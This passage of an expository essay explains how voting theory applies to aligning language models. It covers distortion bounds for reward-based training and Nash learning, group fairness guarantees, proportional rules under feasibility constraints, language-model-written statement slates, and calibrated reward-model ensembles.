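Distances rule out some patterns of disagreement. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person likes x and y a lot, and another likes x a lot, the second must also like y. Without this assumption, rankings can be a much worse guide to welfare. Consider three voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, x, b, c |
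| 2 | b, x, c, a |
| 3 | c, x, a, b |

Option x wins the Borda count with 6 points to 4 for each of the others, and it beats each of them by two votes to one. But if every voter values their first choice at 1 and everything else at 0, x has a value of 0 for every voter, while each of the others averages one third across the voters. The Borda count and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner therefore have infinite distortion.

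According to Gölz and colleagues, the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. The best such rule elects the option that the most voters rank first, though few theorists would recommend this rule. Rules that use chance do better, but their distortion still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even when everyone's values are on a common scale.

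### What one comparison per person leaves out

To apply distortion to language models, Gölz and colleagues make a more favourable assumption. Each user assigns each response a value u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The larger κ is, the more consistently people choose what they value more. (The paper uses β for κ, but β stands for something else in the formula for the penalised policy.) Someone who values two responses almost equally chooses between them almost at random, so the size of a majority now gives some information about how strong people's preferences are.

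Pairwise comparisons don't provide enough information to find the best response. Suppose κ = 5. About 4.8% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 95.2% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.02. The small group almost always chooses a, and the large group chooses it 47.5% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. But the average value of a is 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of the others.

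If each user makes one comparison, no amount of data can identify a, and a guess will nearly always miss it when there are many responses to choose from. Unlike estimation error, this loss doesn't shrink as more people are asked. Asking each person twice could help, since the same few people would choose a both times. But Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to rules, such as the Borda count, that give little probability to an option that loses to every other.

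In general, no rule based on one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ)/(1 − e^−κ).

*Nash learning from human feedback* matches this bound. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy, instead of fitting a reward. With no limit on the policy, the result is a *maximal lottery*. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, where three voting rules elected three different winners, the maximal lottery picks A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. None of the three options wins more than half of its comparisons against this mixture. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for open-ended tasks, developers approximate such a policy by training a model against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

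The proof of the guarantee replaces the curved function σ with straight lines. Let L = ¼ be the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ be its average slope between zero and κ. For any values u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ κ(Lu − ℓv).

Let u be the value of a response from the Nash policy and v the value of one from the best allowed policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best allowed policy, so the left side is at least zero on average. The average of Lu is therefore at least the average of ℓv, so the best allowed policy is at most L/ℓ times as valuable as the Nash policy, which is the bound above.

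Reward-based training without a penalty puts all its probability on the Borda winner. The proof for this rule uses the straight-line approximation twice, so the guarantee is the square of the Nash guarantee.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Guarantee for Nash learning | Guarantee for reward-based training without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
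| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column may be too pessimistic. For large κ, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion of reward-based training is at least about κ, which is still twice the distortion of Nash learning. Direct preference optimization produces the same policy as reward-based training in their model, so the same bounds apply.

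### Why the limit on the policy matters

Gölz and colleagues study a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, rather than the usual penalty for leaving it. They prove that every policy that is optimal under the penalty is also optimal under some fixed limit. Their benchmark is the best policy within the limit.

A limit can make reward-based training much worse. Suppose κ = 5 and there are three responses.

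| Response | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Response b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 3.2%. When users compare a and b directly, a wins 71% of the time. But if c appears in the data 200 times as often as either a or b, these direct comparisons hardly affect the fitted rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. Without a limit, this error does no harm, because c has the highest reward and is also the best response.

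Suppose the reference policy splits almost evenly between a and b, and gives c so rarely that the limit keeps c out of reach. With a limit of log 2 (about 0.69), training can still move the policy freely between a and b.

| Training | Response | Average value | Best allowed value ÷ this value | Best value of all ÷ this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, no limit | c | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward-based, with the limit | b | 0.03 | 6.5 | 32 |
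| Nash learning, with the limit | a | 0.194 | 1 | 5 |

The loss grows quickly as people choose more consistently. In a similar example with κ = 10, only 0.02% of users want b and the rest value a at 0.1, and the best allowed response is 500 times as valuable as the chosen one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training and direct preference optimization can grow exponentially with κ. If some pairs of responses are overrepresented in the data, the distortion can exceed any bound that depends only on κ. The guarantee for Nash learning in the earlier table holds for every reference policy, limit and way of choosing the pairs.

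These bad cases require the compared responses to differ greatly from those the reference policy gives. It is an open question whether reward-based training can do as badly when annotators compare responses sampled from the reference policy. The choice of pairs also matters for leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, ranks the models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry scores. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that its ranking could depend heavily on which models it pairs, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

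In the last row of the table, Nash learning has a perfect ratio of 1, although c would be worth five times as much to users. This is because the ratio compares the trained policy only with the best policy the limit allows. A penalty so strong that it allowed only the reference policy would give every training method a distortion of 1. Halpern and colleagues instead define distortion against the best of all policies, and by that standard the policy trained with Nash learning has a distortion of at least 5. A developer needs the narrower benchmark to choose between training methods and the wider one to decide how far to let training move the model.

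### A benchmark for each group

A policy can also do well on average but serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares the value each group gets with the value it would get from the best single policy for that group within the limit. The paper also lets the model respond differently to different groups, for example by using a person's account settings. If half of users value only one response and half value only another, any single policy has an average value of ½, but a model that knows which group a user belongs to can reach 1. Its distortion is then ½, so distortion can be below 1.

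The training method GLHF needs only one comparison per user and allows groups to overlap. With enough data, it gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

Brodkey and colleagues also measure the loss that distortion leaves out. They start from the value that users would get if each received their own favourite response, and split the gap between this and the value of the best allowed policy into a part due to disagreement among users and a part due to the limit on what is allowed. In the example with a, b and c, every user's favourite is worth 1. The best single response for everyone is worth 0.97, so disagreement accounts for 0.03. The best allowed response is worth 0.194, so the limit accounts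 for 0.776. When both parts are small for some group, GLHF comes close to that group's best allowed policy, even if κ is large.

The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, playing sixteen personas. The researchers turned the ratings into one comparison per person for training, then used held-back ratings to measure welfare. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

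| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF, policy depends on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For coffee, both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average welfare but served some group worse than a random choice would have. The comparisons in these tests always followed the ratings, so κ was infinite, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. With κ = 4, the worst-group figures for coffee were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

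These results are exploratory. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, and the answers study used no human raters. They also limited the policies so that none could serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The benchmarks have the same limit, so the figures in the table don't include the loss it causes.

### Unbounded in theory, limited in four datasets

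Random dictatorship, which follows the ideal policy of a randomly chosen person, shows how far a worst-case ratio can differ from the losses researchers observe. Suppose half of a model's queries are about detail and half about sources. Eli's weights for the two are (1.1, 0.9) and Fay's are (−0.9, −1.1), so Eli's ideal model always includes both and Fay's includes neither. An equal lottery between these models gives each person a welfare of zero, the same as coin tosses. A model that always gives detail and never gives sources would give each person 0.05, so the ratio of this welfare to the lottery's is infinite.

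The loss of 0.05 is small compared with the 0.5 each would get from their own ideal model. Their preferences almost cancel out, so any single policy can gain very little average welfare, and the ratio is infinite because the lottery gains none. If 1 were added to everybody's welfare, the loss would still be 0.05 but the ratio would be only 1.05. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any random dictatorship, some population makes the ratio as large as you like, unless only one person's welfare counts. They also prove that the absolute loss is at most the greatest distance between two feasible impacts, multiplied by the average distance between a person's weights and the population's average weights.

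The equal lottery's losses on the four datasets, 15.7% to 41.8%, correspond to ratios of only 1.19 to 1.72. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good or bad and disagreed about how much each one mattered, so their ideal policies were often similar. People disagreed more about which features were good or bad in the data on driverless cars and language models, but their preferences were far from cancelling out the way Eli's and Fay's do.

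The worst case could still occur in another population. A worst-case bound is more useful to a designer who knows nothing about the population, but a designer with data should also report the measured loss.

### What to report

An organiser can report the value of the best conceivable outcome, the best feasible one and the chosen one, along with the value of each for the worst-off group. Suppose again that 30 of the town's residents want only the playground, and that the poll of 20 residents led the council to choose the library and the playground.

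| Outcome | Package | Average agreement | Agreement of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | All three projects | 61.7% | 33.3% (the 30) |
| Best feasible | Library and bus route | 58.3% | 0% (the 30) |
| Chosen | Library and playground | 55.0% | 50.0% (the 70) |

The sampling error lowered average agreement but raised the worse-off group's agreement from zero to 50%, which the averages do not show. Each group's own best affordable package would have given the 70 83.3% agreement and the 30 100%, so under the chosen package their ratios of best to actual agreement are 1.67 and 1.5.

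For a language model, these values are harder to obtain. One comparison per person isn't enough, as the example with 4.8% of users shows, so developers would need ratings or several comparisons from each person. The best conceivable value is usually unknown, but developers can ask people to rate responses that the model would rarely or never give, such as answers written by experts. The highest average rating among these gives an estimated lower bound on the best conceivable value.

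## Giving groups a share when outcomes are constrained

The value of an outcome for the worst-off group shows who loses, but not how much each group should get. One answer is *proportionality*, which means a group with 30% of the people should decide about 30% of the outcome. A welfare floor protects people at a level the developer sets. Proportionality instead gives every like-minded group a claim that grows with its size, without anyone having to name the groups in advance.

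Suppose a town decides ten equally important yes/no issues. Seventy residents want yes on all ten, and 30 want no on all ten.

| Issues decided as the 70 want | Agreement of the 70 | Agreement of the 30 | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Direct scoring follows the majority on every issue, because each issue decided the way the 30 want lowers average agreement by 4 points. A minority of 49 would also lose every issue.

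*Proportional approval voting* (PAV) avoids this by giving less weight to each further decision that a resident agrees with. The first earns one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. PAV picks the outcome with the most points. An eighth decision for the 70 would add 70/8 = 8.75 points, while a third decision for the 30 adds 30/3 = 10, so PAV splits the issues seven to three.

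*Phragmén's rule* reaches the same split by giving every resident imaginary money at the same steady rate. Each decision costs one unit, and its supporters buy it as soon as they have one unit between them. When the 70 have received enough for seven decisions, the 30 have received enough for three.

The fall from 70% to 58% is steep because the two groups disagree about everything. Real electorates may lose much less. Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron (2026), in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots*, applied a proportional rule to 1,070 Scottish local elections. On average, the committees it elected had 97% as many Borda points as the highest-scoring committees.

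### How links between issues block a share

In the ten-issue example, the town can decide each issue independently. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) uses a case with two people and two issues to show what happens when the issues are linked. Suppose a town must build either a bridge or a ferry, but not both. One resident wants only the bridge and the other wants only the ferry. Since each is half of the population, each should decide one of the two issues. But deciding whether to build the bridge also settles whether to build the ferry, so one resident gets their way on both issues and the other on neither.

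A town can also lose proportionality by checking feasibility too late. In an example from Kwacz and colleagues, adapted here to the ten issues, 51 residents want yes on everything and 49 want no. Both groups care most about issue 1, then issue 2, and so on. A proportional ranking of the 20 possible answers alternates between the groups, starting with yes on issue 1, no on issue 1, yes on issue 2 and no on issue 2. If the council works down this list and accepts every answer that is still possible, it takes yes on issue 1, has to skip no on issue 1, and does the same on every other issue. The 49 residents get nothing, although the ranking represented them almost exactly in proportion to their numbers.

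Kwacz and colleagues therefore check feasibility at every step. Their rule repeatedly finds the most underrepresented group that can still gain something and adds an answer the group wants. After the 51 get "yes" on issue 1, the 49 get "no" on issue 2, and each group ends up deciding five issues.

### Weighing a group's claim against everyone else's

No rule can give both residents a share in the choice between the bridge and the ferry, so a general definition has to say which claims count. Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, propose a test. Suppose a group has s of the n people and claims ℓ decisions that all its members want. The others may first fix any feasible set of at most

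ℓ(n − s)/s

decisions, which is their proportional share if the group gets ℓ. The group deserves ℓ decisions if, whatever the others fix, the result can still include ℓ decisions that the whole group wants. At least one member must then agree with at least ℓ decisions in the final outcome. Masařík and colleagues call this condition *base extended justified representation*, or base EJR.

In the ten-issue example, suppose the 30 claim three decisions. The others may fix up to 3 × 70/30 = 7, which leaves at least three open, so the claim succeeds. If the 30 claim four, the others may fix nine, which leaves only one open, so the claim fails. In the choice between the bridge and the ferry, either resident can fix one decision and leave the other with nothing, so neither has a valid claim and both outcomes satisfy base EJR.

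Limits on the outcome can therefore weaken a group's claim. In the original town, 30 of the 100 residents want only the playground. If the town could afford all three projects, any like-minded group with more than a quarter of the residents would deserve to decide one of the three answers. When the town can afford only two, the other residents can choose the library and the bus route, which rules out the playground. A group that wants only the playground then needs more than a third of the residents. The 30 fall short, so base EJR allows the town to choose the library and the bus route, an outcome that matches none of their answers.

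Some outcome always satisfies base EJR, whatever the constraints. The proof repeatedly sets aside the group with the largest claim among the remaining people. Suppose the claims of all the groups but one can be met together. If the last group's claim can't be met alongside them, the definition implies that this group's share of the population is larger than its share of the total claims. That can't be true of every group, because both kinds of share add up to 1, so at least one group's claim can be met alongside all the others.

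This proof doesn't provide a practical rule. PAV and Phragmén's rule are practical, but their guarantees hold only if the feasible set is a *matroid*, meaning that whenever one feasible set of choices is smaller than another, something from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without making it infeasible. Committees of a fixed size and independent yes/no issues have this structure. Masařík and colleagues prove that PAV satisfies base EJR for every set of votes exactly when the constraints form a matroid. Phragmén's rule satisfies a weaker version in the same cases, which requires the outcome to contain ℓ decisions each wanted by at least one member of the group, though no single member has to want all of them. The rule that Kwacz and colleagues propose for rankings has the same limit.

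A budget constraint usually isn't a matroid. Suppose the library would use up the whole budget, while the bus route and the playground would each cost half of it. Fifty-one residents want only the library, and 49 want the other two projects. Under base EJR, the 51 deserve one project, so the town has to build the library. PAV gives the library 51 points and the other two projects 49 × 1.5 = 73.5, so it selects those two and leaves the majority with nothing.

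Base EJR counts projects, even though the library costs twice as much as either of the others. Masařík and colleagues also define a version that counts costs. Under this version, the 51 residents don't deserve the library, because a group needs more than two thirds of the population to claim the whole budget when a competing project costs half of it. The 49 deserve one of their cheaper projects. Counting costs seems fairer here, since the 51 make up about half of the town and the library would take all of its money.

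When costs are included, Phragmén's rule guarantees a group part of what it deserves, even without a matroid. A group with 10% of the people gets about 90% of its claim, by a weaker standard that counts every decision at least one member wants. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends this approach to people who give each option a numerical value. Because strength of preference now matters, people in this model can refuse to pay for an affordable option if they will soon be able to afford a better one.

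### Letting a group redraw its part of the outcome

Mavrov, Munagala and Shen (2023), in *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints*, test an outcome by what a dissatisfied group could do with its own share of the decisions. If the outcome consists of ten decisions, a group with 30% of the people controls three. The others keep any seven of the current decisions, provided that some feasible outcome includes them. The group then chooses up to three more, within the constraints. The group has a valid objection if every member can gain this way, whichever decisions the others keep. An outcome is in the *restrained core* if no group has a valid objection to it.

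If the group of 70 gets its way on all ten decisions, the group of 30 can object, because it can change three decisions whichever seven the larger group keeps. In the choice between the bridge and the ferry, each resident controls one of the two decisions. The resident who got their way can keep one decision, which determines the other, so the other resident has no objection.

Sometimes every feasible outcome faces an objection, even with only one constraint. Mavrov and colleagues therefore allow an objection only if it gives each member at least e ≈ 2.72 times as much as they have now, after adding 1 to the current amount. The outcome that maximises

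Σ log(1 + uᵢ)

over the feasible set never faces such an objection. Here uᵢ is the number of decisions that person i agrees with, or their total value if people value decisions differently. This rule, which maximises *smooth Nash welfare*, again gives the 70 seven issues and the 30 three.

The guarantee is weaker than the rule's result in this example. If the 30 agree with no decisions, they can object, because three is more than 2.72 × (0 + 1). If they agree with one, they would need at least 2.72 × 2, or about 5.4, decisions to object, but they control only three. The guarantee therefore protects them from getting nothing but doesn't ensure a proportional share.

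Masařík and colleagues point out another weakness of the restrained core. Suppose a committee must have 50 men and 50 women. Half the voters support one set of 50 men, the other half support a different 50 men, and nobody supports the women. A committee with all 50 of the first half's candidates is in the restrained core, because the first half can keep those seats and leave the second half only the women's seats. Base EJR would guarantee the second half 25 of the men's seats. The smooth Nash welfare rule would also divide the men's seats equally, so the problem is that the restrained core's definition is too permissive.

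In other cases, the idea behind the restrained core protects a group better. Suppose a committee has 20 seats, with at most 14 for each of two regions, and half the voters support ten candidates, all from the first region. Base EJR guarantees this group only seven seats, even if the other voters mostly want candidates from the second region. Masařík and colleagues prefer a stronger version of EJR that guarantees ten here. Under this version, the other voters can block a claim only with decisions that are part of the actual outcome, so they can't use candidates whom hardly anyone wants. PAV satisfies this version for matroids, but in 2023 it was unknown whether some outcome always satisfies it for other constraints.

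### Complaints that lead to a feasible outcome

Chingoma and colleagues allow a group to complain only about decisions it could change. Suppose a group agrees on t of the m issues and has at least t/m of the people. If its members could reverse one or more of these t decisions, all of which went against them, and still have a feasible outcome, then at least one member must already agree with t of the m decisions. The losing resident in the choice between the bridge and the ferry has no valid complaint, because neither decision can be reversed alone.

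This condition is sometimes impossible to satisfy. Suppose the bridge is too expensive, so the town can decide only whether to have a ferry. One resident wants both and the other wants only the bridge. Whoever loses the decision on the ferry agrees with nothing in the outcome, makes up half the population, and could reverse that decision, so both possible outcomes violate the condition. Base EJR avoids this problem because neither resident deserves a decision that the other can block.

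Some outcome always satisfies the condition when there are at most three yes/no issues and none has a fixed answer. Chingoma and colleagues construct an example with eight issues and four people in which no outcome satisfies it, even though none of the issues has a fixed answer and each person's favourite outcome is feasible.

They obtain more general guarantees by measuring how tightly the issues are linked. Suppose every link has the form "if we build the café, we must build the library", and changing one decision never forces more than k − 1 others to change. A group's full claim is its share of the population times the number of issues on which its members all agree. If 30% of the population agrees on all 40 issues, its full claim is 12 decisions. If a group has a feasible complaint that involves no more decisions than its full claim, some member is sure to agree with at least the number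 of decisions shown in the table.

| Rule | Guarantee for a claim of c decisions | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | c/k − 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Local-search PAV | 2c/(k + 1) − (k − 1) | 7 | 2 |
| Greedy MeCorA | c − (k − 1) | 11 | 9 |

*Equal shares* gives everyone the same budget and lets supporters of a decision split its price, which is higher if the decision forces others. *Local-search PAV* starts with any feasible outcome and makes feasible changes that raise the PAV score by at least a set amount. *Greedy MeCorA* is an auction in which like-minded groups can pay to overturn decisions. Each change raises the price of the next, and earlier buyers get their money back. No group can buy more than roughly its share.

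The auction has the best guarantee, but it could be slow because it has to consider every set of issues that a group might want to change. Local-search PAV is fast when k is small and fixed. Both methods' guarantees require every ballot to be feasible, which would exclude a resident who votes for more projects than the town can afford. The guarantee for equal shares allows such ballots but covers only yes/no issues.

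### A slate of statements

The bridge and the ferry conflict because the town can have only one outcome. But a group summarising its opinions can publish a slate of several statements, each of which can represent different people. *Generative Social Choice* uses a language model to write such a slate.

If n people want a slate of k statements, each statement represents n/k of them. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if n/k people can be assigned to each statement so that no group of n/k people has a good reason to object. A group has a good reason to object if all its members rate the same other statement at or above some level and rate their assigned statements below that level.

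Suppose 100 people want five statements, each of which can represent only 20 people. If 80 of them share one view and 20 share another, a balanced slate needs four statements for the majority and one for the minority. A slate with one for the majority and four for the minority would still give each person at least one statement they like, but 60 of the majority would be assigned statements they dislike, and any 20 of them could object.

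The process builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. The language model writes a statement for 20 of the remaining people to like as much as possible. This is a *generative query*.
2. The model uses what each person wrote to predict how they would rate the statement. This is a *discriminative query*.
3. The process adds the statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and repeats the first two steps with everyone else.

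Earlier systems could choose only among statements that participants had submitted, but a language model can also write a compromise that nobody has proposed. If both kinds of query are perfectly accurate, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation. In tests, the generative queries consistently produced statements with high agreement.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the guarantee to statements with different costs and to models that make mistakes. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most β, and the statement a model writes falls short of the best possible one by at most δ and may satisfy only a fraction γ as many people. If costs add no further error, a group can have a good reason to object only if it is at least 1/γ times as large as before and its members would rate another statement more than 2β + δ higher. With β = 0.5, δ = 1 and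 γ = 0.8, a group would need 25 people instead of 20 and a statement that is more than two points better.

These errors may be largest for the people who most need the guarantee. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely gave traditional or religious answers. If a model can't write a statement that people with traditional or religious views would endorse, δ is large for them, and the guarantee is too weak to ensure that the slate represents them well.

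### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also keep several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits them so that they disagree roughly as often as people do. An ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

Such an ensemble can represent a Condorcet cycle, which no single set of scores can fit. Three reward models that rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B exactly match the annotators' votes in the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities.

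The researchers fitted eight reward models to each of several datasets, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. On prompts held back from training, the first two to four models were enough to match the annotators' votes better than any single model that only picks a winner could. On a pair that divides annotators 70 to 30, such a model is wrong by at least 30 percentage points, while three models that divide two to one are wrong by about 3 points. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another.

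The datasets didn't identify the annotators, so the experiment couldn't show whether each reward model represents a real group. Suppose half of the annotators prefer religious to secular replies about grief, and half prefer formal to informal replies about work. One pair of reward models could combine religious with formal and secular with informal, while another pair could combine religious with informal and secular with formal. Both pairs match the shares of votes on each topic, but at most one can match which preferences occur together in the population.

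### Who chooses from the slate

A slate of statements doesn't settle a decision that requires one outcome. A town with money for one hospital can publish five statements about where to put it, but somebody still has to choose a site. If the council chooses, a minority's statement may have no effect. If residents vote on the five statements, 70 of them can again outvote the other 30.

A developer with several reward models faces the same choice for every reply. Averaging the scores produces a single reward again, and A, B and C tie in the example with the cycle. Training a separate policy for each reward model and picking one at random would give each view its share of replies over time, but many users would get a reply they like less. Letting users choose avoids this, but only when a reply affects no one else. When it does affect others, as with persuasive political messages, those people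 have no say in the user's choice.
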